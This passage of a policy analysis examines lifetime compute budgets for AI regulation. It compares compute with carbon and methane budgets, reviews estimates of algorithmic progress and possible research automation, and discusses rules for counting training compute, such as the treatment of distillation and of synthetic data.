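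Some training runs do build on earlier ones. If a developer trains a model in ten successive runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, each continuing from the last, the result may come much closer to a single run of 10²⁷ than ten models trained separately would. One model can also produce synthetic data to train the next. A regulator couldn't tell from the FLOP alone how much runs build on each other.

A very large run may also gain less than the logarithm suggests. Scaling laws describe the best balance between compute, data and parameters, so extra compute helps less if data runs short. The article cites an estimate that language models will use up all public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, although synthetic or private data might postpone this.

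GPT-3 also came before reasoning models, whose capability depends on the compute used to answer a single question as well as the compute used in training. Concentrating compute matters here too, because a thousand quick attempts at a hard problem may all fail where one long attempt succeeds.

### Models and methods outlast the budget

When net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, the temperature should stay fairly steady. The IPCC cites model estimates that put any further change within about 0.19°C in either direction. A country that uses up its carbon budget and stops emitting therefore adds little more to warming, though it doesn't undo the warming it has already caused.

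At first sight, compute looks similar. A trained model is a file of numbers that lasts as long as somebody keeps a copy, so a firm still has its model after using up its budget. If the budget covers all computation, the firm could no longer run the model, but it could give or sell a copy to anyone with allowances left, or someone could steal one. At Bornstein and Bedi's estimate of 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per query, somebody with 10²⁴ FLOP could ask a model more than a billion questions, even if training it had taken a thousand times as much compute. Fine-tuning can then increase the model's capabilities with far less compute than the original training required. The world's AI capabilities may therefore keep improving after the budget used to train a model is gone.

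Methods are even harder to contain than models. A firm could delete a model if it could find every copy, but it can't make people forget a published technique. The warming caused by carbon is less permanent, since removing enough carbon from the air for long enough would gradually reverse it, according to Allan and colleagues.

Published methods also create a spillover that carbon budgets don't have. One developer's research can make every other developer's compute more productive, whereas one country's emissions barely change the warming from another country's next tonne. For example, two firms might each have a budget of 10²⁷ FLOP. The first uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on experiments, discovers a method that doubles efficiency, and publishes it. Its remaining 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP are now equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ before the discovery. The second firm has used none of its budget, which is now equivalent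 to 2 × 10²⁷. Together they can do as much as 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have done before, although their original budgets add up to only 2 × 10²⁷. If the first firm keeps the method secret, the combined figure is 2.6 × 10²⁷.

A regulator can therefore hold a firm to its budget and still see the firm's capabilities grow because of research elsewhere, including in countries with no budget. The firm also has a reason to let others do the experiments. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* predicts that better algorithms will give many more actors access to capabilities that only a few developers had before. It adds that, because those few developers get there first, they may have time to work out safety practices and defences before the capabilities spread.

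### Is compute more like methane?

Methane may be a better comparison for compute than carbon dioxide. It breaks down in the atmosphere within about a decade, so old emissions stop mattering. The IPCC says that the relation between warming and total emissions has no equivalent for such short-lived substances, and that their annual emissions are a better guide to the warming they cause.

A limit on total emissions would work poorly for a short-lived gas. In a simple model where the gas stays in the air for ten years on average and emissions are steady, the amount in the air approaches ten times the yearly emissions. Emitting 100 units a year for ten years leaves about 630 units in the air at the end. Emitting ten units a year for a century never leaves more than 100. Total emissions are 1,000 units in both cases, but the peak is more than six times higher in the first.

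Serving users is the use of compute most like emitting methane. If AI systems take over jobs, flood the internet with spam or attack computer networks, the harm depends on how many copies are running at once, and the copies stop when the chips stop. An annual allowance or a limit on hardware fits these harms better than a lifetime total. The fit isn't perfect, since an attacker still has the stolen data after the attack ends. The fit gets worse if AI systems do AI research, because serving a model then produces new methods, which last.

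Compute used for research experiments behaves more like carbon dioxide. The results persist, and once published they spread around the world, as carbon dioxide mixes through the air. But they multiply what other compute can do, whereas emissions only add to one another. An early experiment can also be worth more than a late one, because everybody has longer to use the result. Timing has the opposite effect for training runs, so a regulator can't apply the same timing correction to every use of compute.

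For training, the answer depends on what the regulator fears. If the danger is that a capability will exist at all, a trained model is like carbon dioxide, because the capability remains available. If the danger is that one firm or country will get too far ahead, training is more like methane, because the lead fades. With efficiency tripling yearly, a competitor could match today's run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four years with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The original model would be as capable as before, but its owner would need to keep training new ones to stay ahead. Calero's annual cap on R&D compute is aimed at this race and at the overall speed of progress.

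### Can a budget work without a constant?

A supporter of compute budgets could accept all of this and reply that regulators need only something they can count and that developers can't do without, not a law of nature. Christoph, who doesn't treat compute as harm either, argues for counting it because cloud providers already record how many hours customers use each chip, and a regulator can check a physical quantity more objectively than a model's capabilities. He adds that chips, data centres and electricity now hold back the most powerful systems, as well as a shortage of ideas.

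The history of carbon trading supports this reply. The EU's scheme began four years before the papers that established the case for limiting total emissions, so governments ran a cap for years without deriving it from a lifetime carbon budget. Christoph says that emissions under the scheme have fallen by roughly 47%, despite a bad start in which regulators gave out too many permits. The scheme may not have caused all of that fall.

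Factories could safely trade emissions because a tonne of carbon dioxide was already known to do the same damage whichever factory it came from. Calero objected to trading compute on the grounds that FLOP aren't interchangeable in the same way. A limit on compute can be enforced because FLOP can be counted, but that doesn't make them equivalent.

A budget still sets an upper bound. If a firm's lifetime budget is *B*, no model it trains at time *t* can use more than a(t) × B of effective compute. The bound loosens as methods improve, but the firm remains far behind where it would be without a budget. If the hypothetical firm doubled its chips every year with no budget, it would use about 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP in ten years, more than 250 times its budget of 5 × 10²⁷. Better software would raise what the firm can do in both cases, so it wouldn't close that gap. This may be enough for someone who mainly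 wants AI to progress more slowly than it would without limits, but it isn't enough to keep a specific dangerous capability from appearing, because a(t) × B will eventually pass any fixed level if methods keep improving.

A regulator could respond by reducing the remaining budget whenever methods improved. Scientists revise carbon budgets too, but mostly because they have a better estimate of how the climate already behaves. The regulator would be revising the compute budget because each FLOP now produced more capability, and would have to decide each time how much further progress to allow. The original lifetime total would then mean little, and the scheme would work much like a series of annual caps.

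## How fast does better software erode a fixed compute budget?

Better software probably cuts the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of several each year. If the factor is ten, which is one informed guess, a firm could match today's best model in two years with 1% of the compute. Estimates of the yearly factor are very uncertain, ranging from less than 2 to 60. A budget would also slow the search for better software, since research uses compute, but many past discoveries needed surprisingly little of it.

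### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year. The figure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

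Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a faster rate. They combined results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score for 179 models. This let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b,

where *C* is a model's score, *F* is the FLOP used to train it, *k* is how strongly the score responds to compute, and *b* is the quality of the software. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168 across three generations of its Llama models. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same score a year later with less compute, by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

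This result depends heavily on *k*, which varies between generations. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of about 4 and Llama 3.1 gives about 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also estimate that if training compute stayed fixed, better software would raise the score by about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The leading models have gained about 0.55 points a year, so on the central estimate, freezing the size of training runs would remove a bit less than half of that progress.

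The highest estimates are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Barnett also works. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. For each level of capability, the author found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by the author's judgement gives a factor of about 60. The author expects something like 20 over the following year, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 2 and 200.

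A single unusual model can distort this kind of estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would be a factor of 5¹², or over 200 million, in a year. Anson Ho gives this example in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 survey from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Developers also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, so scores may rise faster than real ability.

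Ho is just as critical of the threefold estimate from 2024, which he helped to produce. It falsely assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too fast, although the rate could also be too slow. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64.

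Ho's own best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Unlike most of the estimates, his guess covers all of post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Public data on post-training compute are too scarce to measure a trend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also from February 2026, cites two lower figures, a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3 based on the falling price of using open models.

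Some catch-up progress comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Such figures normally leave out the compute used to train the large model, which makes the small one look extremely efficient. Distillation could help a firm with little budget left catch up with the leader. It wouldn't help anyone go beyond the best existing model, so it does less to raise the highest capability possible under a budget that applies to everyone.

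### Do the gains depend on scale?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest assumption about algorithmic progress, that a new method saves the same fraction of compute in every training run. They trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

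The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, was the great exception. It replaced an older kind of network, the LSTM, and its advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about the size of a notable model's training run in 2023, gives a factor of 352. Gundlach and colleagues also include the other improvements, such as a better rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and its training data, and get a total factor of about 3,360 since 2012, or a factor of 2.1 a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same improvements might save only a factor of 20, or about 1.3 a year.

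If this is right, much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas was developers using more compute to get more from a few old ones. A budget that kept training runs from growing would stop that part of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues say that limits on compute, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

It's risky to rely on this. According to Epoch AI, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions extend the trend to 10²³, five orders of magnitude further. A budget might also keep training runs at a fixed but very large size. If the hypothetical firm trained every model with 10²⁶ FLOP and someone then invented a design that improved on existing ones as much as the transformer did, the firm would get the large-scale gain immediately.

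Better data could also keep software improving under a budget. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, Patel and Han took one published training recipe and one collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data saved a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, while the newest recipe saved only 3.7. Used together, they saved 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. (Multiplying the separate savings would give 44, so the two kinds of improvement partly overlap.)

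Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which can learn from a lot of mediocre text. They also point out that developers can filter the same internet only so many times. But Ho thinks better data probably explains why AI improved so much over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A compute budget would slow this kind of progress less than it would slow progress that depends on ever larger training runs.

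The table shows how long each rate, if it stayed constant, would take to reduce the compute needed for a given capability to 1% of its present level.

| Estimate | What it covers | Factor per year | Time until 1% is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining experiments up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 10 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, extended to the scale of notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 6 years |
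| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 4 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores, mostly pretraining | 6 | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training | 10 | 2 years |
| MIRI | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 1.7 to 1.1 years |

The figures at the top and bottom of this table have very different implications for a scheme that must work for a decade. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) uses a range of 3 to 60 and concludes that governments would have to keep lowering any threshold on training compute. He thinks they would probably also need to restrict AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

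All these rates come from years when developers' compute was growing quickly. None directly measures how fast software would improve if it stopped growing.

### How much compute did past discoveries need?

Barnett's 2025 paper addresses this question by examining the compute behind individual discoveries. He listed 36 pretraining improvements that developers used in two leading open models, Llama 3 (from Meta) and DeepSeek-V3 (from the Chinese company DeepSeek). He then read the paper that introduced each improvement and, where the details allowed, worked out the total FLOP for its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

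Many of the totals are tiny. The experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the hypothetical firm's chips would perform in one second. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible amount of compute. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the improvements, as would a limit of eight H100s, a common type of AI chip.

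These caps apply to each improvement separately, but a cumulative budget would count them all. The figures in Barnett's list add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the hypothetical firm's chips could perform in about ten hours, using 0.03% of its lifetime budget. Even if the true total were a hundred times higher, it would be only 3% of the budget, and the list covers a decade of work by many organisations.

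Developing a method probably takes much more compute than this. Published papers mostly leave out failed experiments, and they also leave out the earlier research that made the discovery possible and later work to check that the method still helps in a large model. Barnett couldn't include secret methods from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he didn't look at post-training. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would waste less of it. They could run smaller tests, abandon bad ideas sooner and look for methods that need fewer experiments.

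The list also includes thirteen improvements that would do little to stretch a budget counted in FLOP. They perform the same mathematics more efficiently, for instance by splitting the work between chips so that the chips spend less time waiting. This saves time and makes larger runs practical, but mostly doesn't reduce the number of operations. These improvements also took very little compute to discover, and account for eight of the nine on the list that needed a negligible amount.

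Leaving out the thirteen improvements that only make the same mathematics faster makes a tight cap look more effective. With a cap of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per improvement, researchers could still have made 21 of the 36 improvements, including twelve of those thirteen. They could have made only nine of the other 23, but one of those is the transformer, which a simple count weights the same as a minor adjustment.

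Research also needs more compute each year. Among improvements that needed more than negligible compute, the FLOP per improvement grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The speed of researchers' hardware grew by a factor of 2.14 a year, but computing power per dollar grew by only about 1.3, so cheaper chips can't explain the whole increase. If the trend continues, a typical improvement will take about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks that caps at this level might slow progress. A budget of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would still cover 5,000 such improvements. By about 2035, at the same growth rate, one improvement would use a tenth of that budget.

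This extrapolates a long way from 27 data points, and part of the growth may just reflect how much compute researchers had available. It still suggests that a budget would slow software progress much more in its later years than at the start.

### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

People did nearly all the research behind these figures. If AI systems took over this work, a firm might make discoveries much faster with the same compute. Each advance would help produce the next, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that if this feedback loop is strong enough, AI could become extremely powerful without any new hardware.

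The strength of the loop depends on the returns to research, *r*. Doubling all the research done so far multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2ʳ. Suppose better efficiency lets the same chips do proportionally more research. If *r* = 1, the next doubling of total research takes twice as much work, but the AI workforce is also twice as productive, so the doubling takes as long as the last one. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more if *r* is below 1. According to Epoch AI, published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

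The effect on a compute budget depends on how many FLOP each doubling of cumulative research uses. Suppose the first uses 10²⁶. If r = 2, efficiency quadruples, so the next doubling requires twice as much research but a quarter as many FLOP per unit. It uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the one after that uses 2.5 × 10²⁵. The total never exceeds 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, however many doublings there are, so a budget of that size would not limit progress. If r = 0.5, each doubling uses 1.41 times as many FLOP as the last. Ten would use about 7.5 × 10²⁷, more than the hypothetical firm's lifetime budget.

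Progress can't be unlimited, so the model must be wrong somewhere. One likely flaw is that it treats research as pure thought. AI researchers also have to try out their ideas, and a clever researcher may need as many FLOP to train a test model as a mediocre one.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace research compute with more researchers. In its main model, the two are good substitutes, so a large AI workforce could make up for a shortage of compute. But when the model accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, there is almost no substitution, and extra researchers would add very little without more compute. The data are limited, and the two versions of the model have opposite implications for a compute budget.

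In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of a University of Chicago team reports more evidence for a bottleneck: the team found that the largest advances historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The transformer seems to contradict this, since it needed very little compute in Barnett's list, but the two findings may be compatible. Its inventors could test it on translation with little compute, while most of its value appeared in much larger models years later. Gundlach and colleagues warn that methods like this can look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers without much compute may overlook them. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

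Ho leans towards thinking that compute would be a strong bottleneck, but he gives something like a 15% chance that automated research could improve software by five orders of magnitude in a year. His main doubt is that, if most progress comes from better training data, AI systems might be able to produce that data without ever larger training runs. Patel and Han mention a similar point from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who notes that automated researchers could test many ways of selecting data and keep the best. Such tests also use compute, but perhaps not much. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow the feedback loop without stopping it.

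Compute and data may not be the only obstacles. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, that millions of AI researchers might struggle to divide their work and combine the results. The newest models also leave the question of compute unsettled. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) considers when AI can replace human researchers but leaves shortages of compute for training and experiments to future work.

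### How far has automation gone?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, is the most thorough recent analysis of how better algorithms affect later research, both directly and by producing more capable AI assistants. It suggests that these effects aren't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, and that shortages of human labour, experimental compute or training compute could weaken the feedback loop. METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, published a note by two of the co-authors, *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), which describes the paper as a series of simple models. The paper therefore can't rule out that this will change as AI systems become more capable.

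AI companies report rapid progress in automating their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from using chatbots for short pieces of code to using agents that write and edit entire files. IFP reports that Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. Anthropic chose the task and measured the result, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test would be.

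Outside evidence is more mixed. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would normally take a very large effort rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. But IFP notes that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in overall AI progress as of August 2026, whereas Anthropic's benchmarking suggested a faster trend. Writing code faster may not help much if researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

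### Experiments or a larger model?

Under a fixed budget, every FLOP a firm uses for experiments is one it can't use to train its final model. Suppose the hypothetical firm reserves *B* FLOP for its next model, and uses *X* of them for experiments and the rest for the final run. Suppose also that the efficiency of its methods rises in proportion to Xʳ, where *r* now measures the returns to experimental compute. The effective compute of the final run is then proportional to

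Xʳ(B − X).

This is largest when X = rB/(1 + r), so the firm should use half its compute for experiments if r = 1 and a third if r = 0.5.

The table gives an example with B = 10²⁷ FLOP and r = 1. Efficiency is 1 if the firm uses 10²⁶ FLOP for experiments.

| Experiments | Efficiency | Final run | Effective compute of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 | 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
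| 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁶ |

If the regulator halves the amount to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the firm's best split is 2.5 × 10²⁶ for experiments and the same for the final run. Its efficiency is then 2.5, and its effective compute is 6.25 × 10²⁶, a quarter of what it was before, because the firm has both a smaller final run and worse methods.

This works only if the firm depends on its own experiments. If it can copy methods from published research, it will put its whole compute budget into the final run, and halving the budget will halve the result. A budget that covered every developer would slow published research too, unless discoveries that took little compute, like those in Barnett's list, were enough to keep it going.

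The need to test ideas at scale makes the choice harder. Ten tests at a tenth of the final run's size use as much compute as the run itself. Smaller tests would let the firm try more ideas, but it would be more likely to pick one that fails in the final model or reject one that would have worked.

Real companies seem to devote a much larger share of their compute to experiments than in this example. Calero's estimate that final runs account for about a tenth of R&D compute would imply that r = 9, which is far too high to be plausible. A better explanation is that companies expect to use what they learn in many later models and to have more compute every year.

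A lifetime budget would change those expectations, because towards the end there would be few future models left for research to improve. It would then make sense to stop most research and put the remaining compute into one last run.

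## Which computation should be charged to the budget?

The simplest rule for a compute budget is to charge each operation once, when a chip performs it, to whoever ran the job. Most published rules for counting compute instead estimate how much computation went into a single model, to compare it with a threshold. A regulator who added up such estimates across a firm's models would count some computation several times and miss most of the rest.

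### How emissions accounts deal with this

Companies usually report emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard with three "scopes". Scope 1 covers what a company emits directly, for instance from its own furnaces. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its supply chain, including the production of its materials and the use of the products it sells.

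A tonne of carbon dioxide from a power station counts towards the power company's scope 1 emissions and also towards the scope 2 emissions of a factory that buys the electricity. This shows each company what it could influence, but adding up every company's report would count the tonne twice. The EU's cap-and-trade scheme avoids the problem by making only the direct emitter surrender allowances, though the factory still pays through a higher electricity price.

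Countries have a similar choice when counting carbon emissions. Official national totals include emissions within a country's borders. Consumption-based accounts assign emissions to the country that uses the product, so a steel beam made in China and used in Germany adds to Germany's total. Either method gives the right world total if every country uses it. If countries use different methods, the combined accounts will count some emissions twice and leave others out.

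Applied to compute, scope 1 would cover computation on a firm's own chips, scope 2 computation on chips it rents, and scope 3 the computation used to produce any models and data it gets from others.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. If a regulator charged compute to the owners of the chips, these two labs would need hardly any allowances. The cloud companies would need them instead and would pass on the cost. This could limit the world's total compute, but it couldn't limit a particular lab's total, because the lab could always rent from another owner. To limit a lab's total, the regulator has to charge compute to the user, meaning the firm that decides what the chips run.

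The budget would also have to count computation by users other than the best-known AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

### Rules for counting one model's compute

Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

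Other organisations and researchers would count different computation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) start from the computation that directly contributes to changing the final model's parameters. The most lenient recommendations are in *Measuring Training Compute*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would count all the computation a developer used in developing the final system, with two exemptions.

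Aguirre traces a model's computation furthest back. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, he defines a "compute causal graph" as all the computations that could have changed a model's output if their results had been different. If an AI model did one of those computations, the graph also includes the computation behind that model, and so on until it reaches a significant contribution by a human.

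| Item | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Not counted | Not counted | No rule | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted | Counted only if the data depend on the current state of the model in training | No rule | Counted | Counted |
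| Failed runs | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Counted | Not counted if a human discarded them |
| Open models built into the new one | Counted | All counted if merged, otherwise only the largest | Counted if combined and trained further | Mostly not counted | Counted |
| Training done only to reduce risks | Counted | Counted | No exemption | Not counted | No exemption |
| Number format | All operations equal | All operations equal | All operations equal | No rule | No rule |
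| Serving users | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Measured separately, as a rate |

Distillation causes the sharpest disagreement. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 10²⁶ FLOP and then uses its answers to train a student with 10²⁵. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total includes its own training and the generation of the answers, but not the teacher's training, so it could be about a tenth of what Casper and colleagues would count. They call this the "distillation loophole", because a developer could release a very capable model with a small official total. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted training budget of $6 million leaves out the more powerful DeepSeek-R1, which helped to train it. They thought the Commission's draft rules, in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify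 the scope* (2025), would count the teacher's training, but the final version explicitly excludes it.

Generating synthetic data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so counting only the learning would have missed over 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count these games, because their value depended on how well the model was playing at the time, but not data that could just as easily train another model. The Commission would count private data in either case. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count all 100. But data that anyone can access are exempt, so a developer could avoid the charge by publishing its data first.

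Whether failed runs count can depend on whether a human or an AI system evaluated them, a problem that will grow as AI systems do more of the research. The Commission leaves out computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. Aguirre leaves out trials that humans judged and discarded. If an AI system runs a thousand experiments, picks the best method and trains the next model with it, no human has learnt or judged anything, so on a literal reading all thousand experiments count. Most of them would not count if a person had read the results and made the same choice.

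Casper and colleagues would exempt open models and data because everyone can already use them for free. They suggest an exception for anything the developer itself released shortly before starting, for example within six months, because a developer could otherwise publish a half-finished model, download it again and count only the second half of the training. There is also disagreement over how to count compute when models are combined. Suppose a developer builds a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parts for each input, out of ten existing models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ten add 10²⁶ FLOP to the new model's total. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest model's compute, here 10²⁵ FLOP, although they admit that a developer could hide compute this way. If the developer instead merged the ten into a single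 set of parameters, Erben and colleagues would add up the compute of all ten, counting any shared starting model only once.

The other exemption Casper and colleagues propose is for safety work, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, as long as the developer can give auditors a rigorous argument that the work doesn't also make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues warn against exempting safety training because it often makes models more capable as well as safer. Developers would be more tempted to mislabel research under a lifetime budget, since every exempt FLOP leaves them another to use on capabilities. A separate, fixed allowance for safety work might be a reasonable compromise, because a firm could pass off capabilities research as safety research only up to that amount.

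### From one model to a whole firm

In one year, the hypothetical firm with 100,000 chips trains a teacher model, uses one set of the teacher's answers to train two student models, and rents extra capacity in another country. The figures are invented and are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Activity | Own chips, at home | Rented chips, abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and failed runs | 50 | 0 |
| Training the teacher | 10 | 0 |
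| Generating the teacher's answers | 2 | 0 |
| Training student A | 0 | 1 |
| Training student B | 0 | 1 |
| Safety tests | 3 | 0 |
| Serving users | 55 | 10 |
| Total | 120 | 12 |

If the regulator charges each operation once to the firm that ran it, the firm must surrender allowances for 132 units, or 1.32 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 26% of its lifetime budget of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Suppose the regulator instead adds up the three models' totals and includes the teacher's training in each student's total. The teacher's total is 10 units. Each student's is 13, made up of 10 for training the teacher, 2 for generating the answers and 1 for its own training. The sum is 36, although the firm performed only 14 units of computation, because the regulator has counted the teacher's training three times and the answers twice. A third student trained on the same answers would use one more unit of compute but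 add 13 to the sum.

Excluding the teacher's training from the students' totals, as the Commission does, reduces the sum to 16 units. The answers are still counted twice, and the sum leaves out the other 118 units, which were used for experiments, tests and serving users.

Including the teacher's computation makes sense for a threshold, because the regulator wants to know how capable each student might be, and a student inherits much of its teacher's ability. A budget limits total computation, and the firm has already surrendered allowances for the teacher, so including the teacher again with each student would count the same computation more than once. Aguirre's measure of the compute behind a single answer would cause the same problem, because it includes all the computation used to train the model. It may be a sensible measure of one answer, but the sum over a billion answers would include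 the training a billion times.

A regulator that wants both a budget and thresholds for individual models needs two sets of records. The first lists each operation once. The second shows which models and data were used to produce others, so that the regulator can work out the compute behind any one of them without charging it to the budget again.

Thresholds can also exclude small jobs that a budget would have to count. The European Commission treats a firm that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If ten firms each used 30%, none would reach the threshold, but together they would use three times as much compute as the original developer.

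The ledger would also make it easier to charge for purchased answers. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who queries another company's private model often can't know how much compute the answers took, and would have to estimate it. Under the ledger, the company that runs the model surrenders the allowances and includes their cost in its price, as the power station does.

### Computation and models from abroad

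The home country would charge the firm for 120 units if it counted only computation within its borders, and for 132 if it counted everything the firm ran. Territorial charging is simpler because the data centres are within the government's reach, but it is also easy to escape. The firm could reduce its charge from 120 units to 65 by moving the rest of its serving abroad, without doing any less computation.

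Charging the firm wherever it operates would prevent this, provided other countries cooperate. If the home country charges its firms for their computation worldwide and the host country charges for all computation within its borders, both charge the firm for the 12 units it ran abroad. The home country could credit the firm for allowances it surrendered to the host, much as tax authorities often give credit for foreign tax. If the home country charges only for computation within its borders and the host charges only its own firms, neither country charges for the 12 units.

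Finished models are harder to handle than rented chips. If a foreign company outside the scheme trains a teacher model, the domestic ledger will record only the small training runs of the student models. The regulator could charge for the imported computation, just as some governments charge for the carbon emitted in making imported steel. But unlike a tonne of steel, a model can be used by any number of firms at once. If a thousand firms each had to surrender allowances for an open model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, they would use up 10²⁸ FLOP of their budgets for a single training run. If only the first firm were charged, every firm would wait for another to use the model first. The regulator could also divide the charge equally, but it would need to know in advance how many firms would use the model.

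Exempting open models may be the most practical answer, although firms could then build on any amount of foreign computation without it counting against the budget. For models sold privately to a few customers, charging that computation to the budget when the model is imported seems more workable.

Synthetic data from outside the scheme would be even harder to trace, because AI-written text is now mixed in with the rest of the internet. A regulator could pick a date when AI-written text was still rare and treat everything older as human-made. It would then have to decide how much computation to assume went into anything newer. The Commission avoids this question by exempting publicly accessible data, on the grounds that developers may be unable to tell which data are synthetic.

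### How AI companies divide their compute

A budget that covered only final training runs would miss almost all of a leading lab's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users, and final runs are only a small part of R&D, as Calero noted. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. They estimate 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

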